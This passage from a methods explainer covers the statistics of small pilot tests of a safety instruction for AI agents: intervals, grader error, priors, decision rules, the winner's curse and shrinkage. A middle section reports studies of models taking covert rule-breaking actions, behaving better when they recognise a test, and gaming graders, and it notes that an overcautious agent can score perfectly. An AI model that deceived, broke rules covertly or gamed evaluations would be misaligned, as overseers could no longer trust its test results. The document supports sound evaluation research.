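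Arawjo (2026) tested a wider range of methods in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, using simulated data and samples from real benchmarks, mainly with 15 to 100 items. Arawjo also recommends Wilson's interval for a single rate. For paired yes-or-no results, a simple adjusted interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Nearly all bootstrap intervals fell short of their stated coverage, and for paired yes-or-no results none reached it even with 100 items. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The constructed pilot has 15 runs per arm, but only five items if each scenario counts as one item.

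The method used to calculate an interval can determine whether a difference is significant. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the memory that an agent writes for itself, compared two groups among 360 runs on 36 facts. The difference was barely significant when the runs were treated as independent. Correcting for the design effect of 1.69 gave an interval that included zero, but a bootstrap that resampled whole facts gave one that did not. The paper relies on the bootstrap, but 36 facts are a weak basis for that choice because bootstrap intervals were often too narrow in both sets of simulations.

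Resampling whole clusters is more reasonable when there are many of them. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare teams of AI agents on the same mathematics problems, with 400 to 1,600 problems per model.

Small samples are common in safety research. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, cite tests of attacks on models' safeguards that used 40 to 159 prompts. They calculate that if an attack works on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate is 42% to 58%, without accounting for randomness in the model's answers.

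### When the grader is also a model

None of these intervals accounts for grading errors. An AI grader that misses half the misbehaviour in both arms will make the difference between them look smaller, but it will not create one. A grader that makes different errors in different arms is a greater danger because it can create a difference where none exists.

Suppose the agent actually misbehaves in 40% of runs both with and without the instruction. The grader never flags a harmless run, but it catches 90% of the misbehaviour without the instruction and only 60% with it, because the instruction makes the agent talk about asking permission even when it has already overstepped. The measured rates will be 36% and 24%, a false improvement of 12 points. The grader will still be right on 90% of trajectories, for a kappa of 0.78, the same as between the two graders in the constructed pilot. With 15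 runs per arm, the false improvement would usually not be statistically significant. With 300 independent runs per arm, it would be significant about nine times in ten.

Arawjo found this pattern in simulations. For scores on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement with human graders was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often described as almost perfect. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced false positives, but in one case with a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of tests still found an effect that did not exist, when the intended rate was 5%.

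Arawjo also demonstrated the problem on real essays by students learning English. Six AI models scored 860 essays on four topics, and their averaged scores agreed reasonably well with human ratings (kappa 0.66). A test on the AI scores showed a clear difference in quality between topics (p ≈ 0.0002), but the same comparison using trained human raters' scores gave p = 0.47.

As a remedy, Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*. People grade a random subset of the items, and the analyst uses their labels to estimate the AI grader's errors, then corrects the result and widens the interval to account for them. With 30 human ratings per topic, the corrected p-value for the essays was 0.31. An average AI grader can add little to the human labels. If it scores 300 trajectories, people label 30 of them, and the squared correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.4, the estimate is about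 as precise as one from 47 trajectories graded by people.

Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels per arm for PPI, so every trajectory in the constructed pilot would need a label. At ten minutes each, one person could grade all 45 in seven and a half hours.

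## Can a pilot show the direction of an effect?

The team in the constructed example might claim only that the instruction helps, and concede that its pilot cannot measure by how much. The calculations below assume, in the team's favour, that all runs are independent and all grades are correct.

### Comparing the arms

| Comparison | Reduction in misbehaviour | 95% interval (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
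| Instruction against no intervention | 27 points | −5 to +53 | 0.21 |
| Instruction against placebo | 20 points | −11 to +47 | 0.39 |
| Placebo against no intervention | 7 points | −25 to +37 | 1.00 |

The intervals come from Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two arms. The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of misbehaving runs as given. The first comparison has eight such runs, and chance alone would split them between the arms at least as unevenly as six to two, in either direction, 21% of the time.

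The comparison with the placebo directly tests whether the instruction's content matters, and its evidence is weaker than that of the first comparison. The placebo arm also does not show that neutral text is harmless or useless, because its interval includes both a 37-point reduction and a 25-point increase.

The data still don't support the claim without the assumption that the arms are independent. For the first comparison, pairing the arms by scenario gives an interval of −8 to +61 points, which includes zero.

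### From a p-value to a probability

The team needs a *prior* to calculate the chance that the instruction helps, which a p-value does not give. The prior describes how likely different effects were before the pilot, and Bayes' theorem combines it with the data.

A flat prior treats every rate of misbehaviour from 0% to 100% as equally likely in each arm. Under this prior, there is about a 94% probability that the instruction reduces misbehaviour. But the prior is implausible for an instruction that is only a paragraph long, because it implies, before any data, a 54% chance that the instruction changes the rate of misbehaviour by more than 27 points in either direction.

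A sceptical prior starts from the view that most such paragraphs do little, and that they are as likely to hurt as to help. It is easiest to write down in terms of odds. The odds of misbehaviour were 6 to 9 without the instruction and 2 to 13 with it, so the odds ratio is 4.3. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 1.466, with a standard error of 0.925. Take as the prior a bell curve for the log odds ratio, with a mean of 0 (no effect) and a standard deviation of 0.5. For an agent that misbehaves in 40% of runs, this prior gives a 95% chance that the rate with the instruction is between about 20% and 64%. The updated estimate is an average of the prior and the data, each weighted by its precision:

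$$\frac{1.466/0.925^2 + 0/0.5^2}{1/0.925^2 + 1/0.5^2} \approx 0.33$$

The pilot has 23% of the weight and the prior has the rest. The odds ratio shrinks from 4.3 to 1.4, and an effect of that size would lower misbehaviour from 40% to about 32%. The probability that the instruction helps is about 77%, up from 50% before the pilot. The probability that it helps more than the placebo is 72%.

One could also defend a more optimistic prior, since safety warnings reduced unsafe behaviour for most models in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. With a bell curve of the same width centred on an odds ratio of 2, the probability that the instruction helps is 98% after the pilot. But it was already 92% before the first run, so the pilot added only six percentage points. Anyone who reports such a probability should report the prior with it.

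Medicine has enough past trials to estimate a prior from them. Van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, used a prior estimated from more than 40,000 trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews to calculate how often an estimated effect has the right sign. For a result with p = 0.3, the chance is 85% under a flat prior and 78% under the Cochrane prior. At p = 0.1, it is 95% and 90%. The constructed pilot's p-value of 0.21 lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so under the Cochrane prior its direction would be right a little over 80% of the time.

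That figure is probably too high. Researchers usually choose a trial's size to suit the effect they hope to find, and the Cochrane prior incorporates that link, but the figure of 15 runs per arm was not chosen that way.

The effect in one trial can differ in direction from the average effect across similar trials. In *Meta-analysis with a single study*, van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025) give an example in which the estimate equals its standard error (p = 0.32). The probability that the treatment helped in that trial is 72%, and the probability that it helps on average in similar trials is 67%. They find that a single trial, however clear its result, never gives certainty about the direction of the average effect. The constructed pilot has one model, one wording and five scenarios, and its effect could reverse in a new setting.

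### How often 15 runs per arm point the wrong way

Readers can judge a claim about direction without a prior by assuming a true effect and calculating what pilots of this size would find. In the table below, the agent misbehaves in 40% of runs without the instruction.

| Result with 15 runs per arm | No effect (40% with the instruction) | Small effect (35%) | Large effect (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
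| More misbehaviour with the instruction | 43% | 32% | 8% |
| The same number of misbehaving runs | 15% | 14% | 8% |
| At least 1 fewer with the instruction | 43% | 54% | 85% |
| At least 2 fewer | 29% | 39% | 73% |
| At least 3 fewer | 18% | 25% | 58% |
| At least 4 fewer | 10% | 15% | 42% |

If the instruction halves misbehaviour, the pilot will usually show the right direction. If it lowers misbehaviour by only 5 points, the instruction will look harmful in nearly a third of pilots, and reducing that share to 5% would take about 500 runs per arm. The team can therefore trust the direction when the effect is large, but it has already conceded that it cannot tell whether the effect is large.

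The constructed pilot found four fewer misbehaving runs with the instruction. An instruction with no effect would do at least that well by chance in about one pilot in ten. That is some evidence that the instruction works, but many teams try several wordings before they report one, which weakens the evidence.

The base rate matters too. If the instruction cut misbehaviour from 10% to 5%, also a halving, only 56% of pilots this size would find less misbehaviour with the instruction, and about a quarter would end in a tie.

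### Should the direction decide whether to go ahead?

Medical statisticians disagree about what to do with such a weak signal. In *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, Sim (2019) accepts that researchers will look at the estimated effect for informal reassurance, but argues that it should play no part in the formal decision to run a main trial, except perhaps in combination with solid evidence from elsewhere.

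Sim relies partly on simulations by Westlund and Stuart, who tested the rule of going ahead if the pilot's estimate exceeds the smallest effect worth finding. They set that threshold at 0.25 standard deviations and simulated 100,000 pilots for each true effect. When the treatment did nothing, 19% of pilots still gave estimates above the threshold. When the true effect was 0.20, just below the threshold, 43% did. When the true effect was 0.50, twice the threshold, the rule wrongly stopped 19% of trials. These percentages are consistent with about 25 people per arm, so a pilot with 15 runs per arm would be wrong more often. Stuart said in a comment on a blog post by Gelman (2018) that the paper grew out of grant review panels, where too many people read too much into effects from tiny pilots.

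Sim argues that confidence intervals do not solve the problem. If researchers require the whole interval to lie above the threshold, hardly any small pilot will pass. If they only require it to include the threshold, a smaller pilot can pass more easily because its interval is wider. Sim's example is a 12-person pilot of splints for stroke survivors with stiff muscles. The researchers wanted a 40% improvement over the comparison group and judged a main trial worthwhile because the intervals for four outcomes all included 40%. Three of those intervals also included a very wide range of smaller effects.

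Sim also points out that small randomised groups can differ by chance. In a pilot on Achilles tendon pain with eight people per group, one group had four men and the other had seven. Pilots with agents mostly avoid this problem because every arm uses the same scenarios.

The reporting checklist by Eldridge and colleagues similarly recommends against making a test of effectiveness an objective of a pilot. If researchers run such a test without adequate power anyway, they should treat it as secondary and add a caveat.

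Lee, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials*, agree that a pilot should not set out to prove a benefit, but they think the usual 5% threshold puts too much weight on avoiding false positives. A false positive in a definitive trial can put a useless treatment into practice, whereas in a pilot it mostly costs a sponsor the price of a larger trial, which will then probably expose the error. They therefore suggest showing 75% and 85% confidence intervals beside the usual 95%. They also cite two statisticians who accept a higher one-sided error rate, the chance that a useless treatment passes. Stallard recommends 0.2 for early drug trials, and Schoenfeld would allow up to 0.25 in pilots.

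A worked example from Lee and colleagues shows the risk. They took the first 40 patients from a completed trial of leg ulcer clinics and treated them as a pilot. Among the 31 patients with full data at three months, the difference between groups was 12.8 points on a 100-point health scale, in favour of the clinics. The 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 26.6, so it included zero. The 90% interval excluded zero, and the 75% interval lay entirely at or above 5 points, the smallest difference they considered important. By a looser standard than 95%, the pilot supported going ahead with the main trial. In the full trial, the difference after twelve months was 3.3 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 10.8. Lee and colleagues note that the early result could have been a false positive or a real benefit that faded.

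They also tried three priors on the early data. The probability that the benefit exceeded 5 points was 88% with a flat prior, 91% with an optimistic one and 58% with a pessimistic one. With a required probability of 75%, the trial would have gone ahead under the first two priors but not the third. Even the pessimistic prior had a mean benefit of 4 points, so a truly sceptical prior would have given a lower probability still.

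Suppose that the smallest reduction worth finding in the constructed pilot is 10 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, the estimate should favour the treatment and the chosen interval should extend to a reduction of at least that size. With 15 runs per arm, even a 75% interval is so wide that any result favouring the instruction passes, and an instruction with no effect gets such a result 43% of the time.

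The one-sided error rates are stricter. The one-sided p-value is 0.11 against no intervention and 0.195 against the placebo, so the instruction passes Stallard's threshold of 0.2 for going ahead in both comparisons. One more misbehaving run in the instruction arm would have raised these values to 0.21 and 0.34, and the instruction would have failed both.

Sim's rule also has a drawback. Because it ignores direction, every useless instruction that passes the feasibility checks goes on to a main study. Wilson, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials*, describe this as a test with a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero, and argue that few funders would want such an extreme balance. A team could instead stop only when the instruction arm does worse. With 15 runs per arm, this would screen out 43% of useless instructions,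 but it would also lose 8% of instructions that halve misbehaviour and 32% of those with a 5-point effect. Losing the instructions with a 5-point effect may or may not matter to the team.

Wilson and colleagues calculated the best balance for a real pilot of a programme to help adults with learning disabilities manage type 2 diabetes. The funder had asked the pilot's team to consider testing for a benefit, and the team raised its planned sample from 30 to 56 people per arm to allow a test with a one-sided error rate of 0.2. Using illustrative values for health gains, trial costs and risk, Wilson and colleagues found that the best design had 41 people per arm and an error rate of 0.39. Its advantage over never testing was worth as much as recruiting 66 fewer participants.

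The result depends on the pilot resembling the main trial. When Wilson and colleagues let the true effects in the two trials differ slightly, with a correlation of 0.9, the best error rate rose to 0.69. At a correlation of 0.6, testing in the pilot had almost no value. This suggests that Sim's rule is too strict when the pilot closely matches the main study and about right when it doesn't. The match becomes weaker if a team rewrites its scenarios or changes to a new model after the pilot.

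Wilson and colleagues also found that the best error rate tends to rise as observations become cheaper. Sim's objection is strongest when the decision to proceed is hard to reverse, as in a clinical trial. A team testing agents that gets an ambiguous result from 15 runs can usually record more runs the next day, and has little reason to drop an instruction because of one bad batch. Human grading is the main cost that might justify stopping early.

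A weak signal about direction is more useful when the team has to choose something anyway. Cancer researchers use "pick-the-winner" designs to choose which of several experimental drugs to take into a larger trial. *A Bayesian pick-the-winner design in a randomized phase II clinical trial* explains that the most common version is attractive because it needs few patients. An alignment team could face a similar choice if it had two wordings of its instruction, no reason to prefer either, and money to take only one into the main study. With 15 runs of each and a coin toss for ties, it would choose the better wording about 89% of the time if the true rates were 40% and 20%, and about 61% of the time if they were 40% and 35%. In the second case, the two wordings differ by only 5 percentage points, so a wrong choice would matter little. Because the design ranks the candidates against each other,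 the winner may still be no better than no instruction.

### What published pilots claim

Most published pilots do what Sim and the checklist advise against. *Feasibility indicators in obesity-related behavioral intervention preliminary studies* (Pfledderer, von Klinggraeff and colleagues, 2023) examined a sample of 600 pilots of programmes on topics such as diet and exercise, with a median of 48 participants. Of these pilots, 93.5% included statistical tests of whether the programme worked, but only 14% reported whether staff had delivered it as planned. Of the pilots with tests, 66% drew a conclusion about benefit, and 80% of those conclusions were favourable. In all, half of the 600 pilots drew a favourable conclusion.

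The same habit appears in surgical research. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* (Chung, Grant and colleagues, 2026) covers 147 studies of hip and knee replacement from 2017 to 2023, all labelled as pilot or feasibility studies. In 82%, the researchers stressed the treatment's benefits over feasibility, and in 27% they presented non-significant or infeasible results as effective or feasible. Chung and colleagues found no consistent improvement over the seven years, although the checklist for pilots came out in 2016.

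A favourable conclusion from a pilot is weak evidence that the intervention has a favourable effect. Researchers often write such conclusions, and a useless intervention produces a result in the favourable direction more than 40% of the time.

### The right direction for the wrong reason

Even if the instruction lowers the number of forbidden actions, it might do so for a reason that makes it useless in practice, and more runs in the same scenarios would not reveal this.

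The agent may become too cautious. If every scenario tempts the agent to overstep, an agent that always stops and asks before acting will get a perfect score. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, faced this problem when they trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes the solution in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* Some training tasks could only be completed by secretly breaking a rule, so the model had to decline them. Others were almost identical but had a legitimate solution, and the model had to complete them. The constructed pilot has no tasks of the second kind. The team could add a version of each scenario in which the agent has permission, and check that it still finishes the job.

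A different problem is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test, and the same project is the best-known example. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research, 2025) trained models to cite and apply written principles against deception. The training covered one narrow kind of secret rule-breaking, and the researchers then tested the models on 26 different evaluations. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Chance cannot plausibly explain falls this large.

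The cause is less clear. Hobbhahn notes that a model would get the same scores whether it had learned not to deceive or had learned to be honest whenever a situation looks like a test of honesty. Only the first would help in real use. There was some sign of the second. After the training, o3 mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 4.5% of cases, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini did so in 5.5%, up from 0.9%.

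To find out whether remarks about being tested cause good behaviour or only correlate with it, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. When they removed passages where o3 had mentioned a test and let it continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. Inserting such passages into reasoning that had none lowered the rate from 24% to 18%. Recognising a test therefore makes o3 behave better.

Recognising the test probably explains only part of the improvement. Inserting the thought of a test cut covert actions by a quarter, while the training cut them about thirtyfold. Even after training, the models mentioned a test in only about one case in twenty. Hobbhahn also thinks recognition is unlikely to account for the whole fall. But these counts include only explicit mentions, and a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

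The problem has grown with more capable models. In an OpenAI training run aimed purely at capabilities, explicit mentions of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, mentioned it in 54% of cases on Apollo Research's strictest measure, and Hobbhahn no longer trusted that model's scores. In July 2026, Apollo reported that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models makes them more likely to do whatever they believe their grader rewards.

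In the constructed pilot, a capable agent that reads a paragraph on asking for permission and then finds a locked folder may infer that someone is testing how it handles permissions. The placebo does not control for this, since neutral text of the same length gives no such hint. Even if the instruction clearly outperformed the placebo, the cause could be that the agent follows the instruction or that the instruction helps it recognize the test.

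The team can start by counting how often the agent's reasoning mentions a test in each arm. A higher count in the instruction arm would suggest that the instruction makes the agent suspect a test, but a low count would not rule this out. A better check is a fourth arm, with text that hints at an evaluation of permissions but does not tell the agent what to do. If misbehaviour falls as far with the hint as with the instruction, recognising a test could explain the whole effect. Fifteen runs would be too few to compare those two arms reliably, but they would show whether the hint makes the agent mention a test at all. The team needs to know that before it does several hundred runs.

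## Why do pilots tend to overstate the size of an effect?

In the constructed pilot, misbehaviour was 27 percentage points lower with the safety instruction. That figure is imprecise, but imprecision alone would not make it too high. If the arms differ only in the instruction and no pilot's result is left out, the estimates are right on average. Suppose the agent really misbehaves in 40% of runs without the instruction and 20% with it. Over many pilots with 15 runs per arm, the estimates would average 20 points, though a typical pilot would miss by about 16 points in either direction.

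Pilots tend to overstate effects because people publish, fund and repeat the ones with large estimates, and a large estimate is usually partly due to luck. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, a term from auction economics, where the highest bidder pays too much on average. *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis* (2017), a blog post by Gelman, explains that even randomised experiments have a similar problem when people focus on the statistically significant comparisons.

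### Selection for significance

With 15 runs per arm, the smallest difference that gives a p-value below 0.05 in Fisher's exact test is 33 points, or five misbehaving runs against none (p = 0.042). Most other significant results need a bigger gap, such as seven runs against one or nine against two. So if the true effect is 20 points, even the smallest significant estimate is too large by two thirds.

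The table gives results for three true effect sizes, assuming that the agent misbehaves in 40% of runs without the instruction and that all runs are independent.

| True reduction | Pilots with p < 0.05 | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2% | 48 points | 9.5 times | 18% |
| 20 points | 11% | 47 points | 2.3 times | 0.2% |
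| 35 points | 52% | 45 points | 1.3 times | below 0.1% |

The significant estimates average 45 to 48 points whether the true effect is 5 points or 35. Their size depends almost entirely on the number of runs, so a reader who sees only significant pilots with this few runs learns very little about how well the instruction works.

The lower a study's power, the more its significant results exaggerate the effect on average. Researchers had known this from simulations, and van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved it for estimates that follow a bell curve in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*. They single out pilot studies because these often have extremely low power. They also prove that when power is 50% or less, the 95% confidence intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time, so reporting the interval along with the estimate doesn't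 solve the problem.

### Errors of magnitude and sign

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) names two ways a significant result can mislead. A *type M error* is an error of magnitude, measured by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. A *type S error* is an error of sign, and its rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. To calculate either, a researcher assumes a plausible true effect based on evidence from outside the study, then uses the study's standard error to work out what results many repetitions of the study would give.

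Gelman and Carlin illustrate low power with a published study that compared women's voting preferences at different points in the menstrual cycle. It reported a difference of 17 percentage points with a p-value of 0.035, which implies a standard error of about 8.1 points. Voting intentions shift little during modern American presidential campaigns, so Gelman and Carlin thought a true difference of 2 points was near the upper end of what was plausible. If the true difference was 2 points, the study had a power of 6%. An estimate had to reach about 16 points in either direction, eight times the assumed effect, to be significant. Significant results would therefore exaggerate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

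The constructed pilot would do about as badly if the instruction lowered misbehaviour by 5 points (first row of the table). A study with 80% power exaggerates the effect by only about 12%. According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and estimates with the wrong sign become a problem below about 10%.

A large sample does not guarantee enough power. Gelman and Carlin also discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the share of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among those of the rest. Most known influences on the sex ratio at birth change it by about 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant estimate would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would, on average, be about eight times too large.

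The weak point of these calculations is the assumed effect, because a critic who assumes a small enough one can make any significant result look exaggerated. The exaggeration ratio is also an average over many imagined studies, so dividing a particular estimate by it doesn't correct that estimate. Gelman has since said the calculations are mainly of rhetorical value for designing studies and interpreting results. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, because the 2014 article had recommended doing them both before and after collecting data. The calculations work well as a warning about what a design can show, and the team in the constructed example could have made the table above before its first run.

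### Large estimates without a significance filter

The constructed pilot's result was not significant, so nobody selected it for significance. Its estimate is still more likely to be too high than too low if small effects are more common than large ones. A pilot can show a 27-point reduction by chance when the true effect is smaller or larger than that, and a smaller true effect is the more likely explanation when large effects are rare.

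This is consistent with unselected estimates being right on average. For a fixed true effect, pilots with low estimates balance those with high ones. But a reader who knows that the estimate is high is averaging only over the possible pilots with high estimates.

van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, measured how large this effect is in medicine, using the main results of 23,551 trials from the Cochrane database. They could not observe the true effects, but they could estimate how those effects are distributed. Each trial's estimate divided by its standard error equals the true effect divided by the same standard error, plus random noise whose distribution is known. They fitted a curve to the observed ratios and removed the noise from it mathematically.

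Van Zwet and colleagues calculated that half the trials had 13% power or less to detect the true effect, and only 12% of trials reached 80% power. Among trials with a p-value between 0.1 and 0.5, the range that includes the constructed pilot, half had estimates at least 1.67 times the true effect, and a quarter had estimates at least 3.6 times the true effect. The median estimate was 1.16 times the true effect for p-values below 0.001, and only 12% of the true effect for p-values above 0.9. They call "winner's curse" something of a misnomer because an estimate can be too large without passing the 5% significance threshold.

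### Publication and applications for money

Published results sometimes show signs that they were selected for significance. Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from medical papers published between 1976 and 2019, again dividing each estimate by its standard error. A ratio beyond about 2 in either direction is statistically significant, and the plot has a striking gap between −2 and 2. They compared these with 732 results from a preliminary step in which researchers test many variables one by one before choosing which to study further. Those results should be largely free of selection, and small ratios were the most common among them. The gap in the larger collection therefore probably comes from selective reporting rather than a shortage of small effects.

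A team can select its results even if it tests only one wording of an instruction and would publish a difference whether misbehaviour fell or rose. Suppose it would explain a fall as the agent following the instruction, and a rise as the instruction suggesting the misbehaviour to the agent. Even if the instruction has no effect, the misbehaviour rates in two arms of 15 runs each will differ by 14 percentage points on average, and the team could explain that difference in either direction.

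Teams also select pilot results when they decide whether to apply for funding. Gelman and Carlin warn that interesting preliminary results most likely overstate the effect. Suppose every team applies for a grant if its pilot has at least three fewer misbehaving runs with the instruction than without it, whatever the p-value.

| True reduction | Pilots that lead to an application | Average reduction in those pilots |
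|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 26 points |
| 5 points | 25% | 27 points |
| 20 points | 58% | 31 points |

Good instructions lead to more applications than useless ones, so the filter helps somewhat. But the pilots behind those applications look almost the same whether the instructions are good or useless. A funder who accepts an estimate of 27 points, or a team that bases its next power calculation on it, will usually expect too large an effect.

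### The best of several variants

Prompts are easy to change, so a team will rarely test only one. Suppose it writes five wordings, all of them useless, and tests each with 15 runs against its own 15 runs without an instruction. Each wording has a 43% chance of looking better than its baseline. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.426)^5 \approx 0.94$$

On average, the best of the five will show a reduction of 21 points. The chance that at least one wording will match or beat the constructed pilot's result of four fewer misbehaving runs is 39%, compared with 10% for a single useless wording. If all five wordings share one baseline arm, the chance that at least one looks better falls from 94% to about 77%, because the results then depend on each other. If the shared baseline has unusually many misbehaving runs by chance, every wording looks good.

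The arithmetic is the same if five teams each test one wording and only the team with the best result writes it up. No team has done anything wrong, and the teams may be unaware of one another.

Leaderboards that rank language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, point out that each model's score is unbiased on its own, but the top score in a ranking tends to be too high. To estimate by how much, they repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and compared the winner's score on the sample with its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average excess because their samples contained fewer tasks than the benchmark.

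On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the two leaders in a February 2026 snapshot were tied at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest estimates came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

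They tested the correction by choosing the winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Before the correction, winners scored 2.38 points higher on average on the half used to select them, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 points. The correction accounts only for luck in which tasks were sampled. If a developer tries many versions of a model and submits only the best one, the score can contain a further bias that can't be detected from the leaderboard's data. The same problem arises when a team reports only its best prompt.

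A team may also leave the search for a good prompt to an AI agent, which then has to decide how often to repeat a promising test. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, studied this decision in a simulated laboratory. Five language models each had 60 noisy measurements to look for the best of 160,000 protein variants, and could use each measurement to test a new variant or repeat an earlier test. In the main version of the task, which was computer-generated, all five models chose a worse variant than a simple scripted strategy did.

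Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little, using only 14% of its measurements on re-tests. In 78% of its runs on the main task, it based its final choice on a single reading. It lost more than the scripted strategy did by choosing the wrong variant from those it had measured. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 re-tested too much, using between 75% and 94% of their measurements on re-tests. They chose almost perfectly among the variants they had measured, but they had measured too few. Karim and Keon replayed Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs with the last round devoted to re-testing its top candidates. At best this recovered about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing wrongly, because dozens of its candidates had only one reading and the last round had only four measurements.

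How much re-testing helps depends on how large the noise is compared with the gaps between candidates. In the generated task, the ten best variants were within about a third of a noise standard deviation of each other, and the scripted strategy did best with one re-test in every round of four. In two versions based on real protein data, the best candidates were much further apart and re-testing hardly helped. Pilots of prompts are more like the generated task. If two wordings have true misbehaviour rates of 40% and 35% and each is run 15 times, the gap is only about 0.4 times the standard error of one wording's measured rate, so a team should expect to re-test its leading candidates.

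Karim and Keon also saw the winner's curse in their own prompts. They tried several wording changes to improve how the models divided their measurements, and only one passed a preregistered test. When they tested that change again with new random seeds, its effect shrank to almost nothing.

### Reporting every variant

The easiest remedy is to report every variant tried, with its counts. Readers who know that the team in the constructed example tested five wordings can compare its result with the 39% chance above instead of the 10% chance for a single wording. The list should include wordings the team dropped after a few runs, and any changes it made to the scenarios or scoring rule after seeing results, because each of these was another chance to get a lucky result. Software can record every run automatically, so the team doesn't have to rely on memory. But a team can't report the variants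 that other teams tried and never published.

When the number of variants is known, the usual correction is to require a smaller p-value. With five wordings, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.01. This reduces false positives but makes the exaggeration worse, as van Zwet and Cator warn. With 15 runs per arm, the smallest difference that meets the stricter threshold is seven misbehaving runs against none, or 47 percentage points. If the true effect were 20 points, a significant estimate would be at least 2.3 times as large as the true effect.

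### Fresh data for the winner

Corrections like the one by Xu and colleagues can reduce the bias, but removing it fully takes new data. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) shows that once researchers have selected a result for significance, no unbiased estimate of the effect can be made from the original data. It also cites a proof that the same is true of a treatment chosen as the better of two from the same sample.

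The team should therefore use the first runs only to choose a wording, then record new runs to estimate its effect. The new estimates will average the wording's true effect, whether that is zero or a 20-point drop in misbehaviour. The baseline needs new runs as well, because an unusually bad baseline may have persuaded the team to continue. Using new scenarios is better still, since the winning wording may happen to suit the original five.

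Estimating the effect from new data removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy. With another 15 runs per arm, the standard error would again be around 16 points. The team also has to report the new result whatever it is, because selecting results again would bring the bias back.

Fresh data do not correct the overstatement in every study. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, distinguish between comparing a few treatments directly and using a predictive model to choose a treatment for each person. In a direct comparison where everyone in an arm gets the same treatment, as in the constructed pilot, each arm's average outcome is unbiased, and a separate sample solves the problem. The problem remains if researchers use a model to predict what would have happened under treatments that people did not receive, and count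 the predicted gains as results. The procedure for choosing treatments favors those whose benefits the model overestimates, and a second model trained on separate data can share the same errors.

In a simulation of matching refugees to cities, Bastani and colleagues arranged the data so that no matching method could beat random assignment. The standard evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%. Of 55 papers from the past decade in a leading management journal, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation. An alignment team would run the same risk if it used a model to pick a different safety instruction for each task, then reported the model's own predictions of how much misbehaviour the instructions would prevent. To avoid this, the team would have to run the agent with the chosen instructions and count how often it misbehaved.

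### Shrinkage from past studies

When new runs are not yet available, a reader can *shrink* the estimate, moving it towards zero by an amount based on the results of earlier studies. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) proposes this for medical trials, again using the Cochrane database. It estimates that a result that just reaches significance overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7 on average.

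The distribution that van Zwet and colleagues published in 2023 implies that, for a result as strong as the constructed pilot's, the expected true effect is about 60% of the estimate, measured on the logarithm of the odds ratio. This lowers the odds ratio from 4.3 to 2.4. With a base rate of 40%, misbehaviour would then fall to about 22%, a reduction of 18 points instead of the estimated 27. The sceptical prior used earlier to judge the direction of the effect shrinks the reduction further, to about 8 points.

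Van Zwet and Cator explain why shrinking estimates works after selection. As people restrict their attention to larger results, an ordinary estimate becomes more biased, whereas the bias of a properly shrunken estimate disappears. On average, shrinkage will understate effects that really are large. A team that believes its intervention has a large effect can show this with more runs, because the estimate shrinks less as its standard error falls.

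The method becomes less reliable the more the new study differs from the old ones, and the constructed pilot already differs from medical trials in how the team chose its size. The calculation also assumes that estimates follow a bell curve, which is a rough approximation when one arm has only two runs with misbehavior.

A better prior for alignment research would come from past tests of safety prompts and training methods, including unpublished ones. Published results have already passed through the filters described above, so a prior based on them alone would shrink new estimates too little.

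## What follows if the behaviour appeared once, or never?

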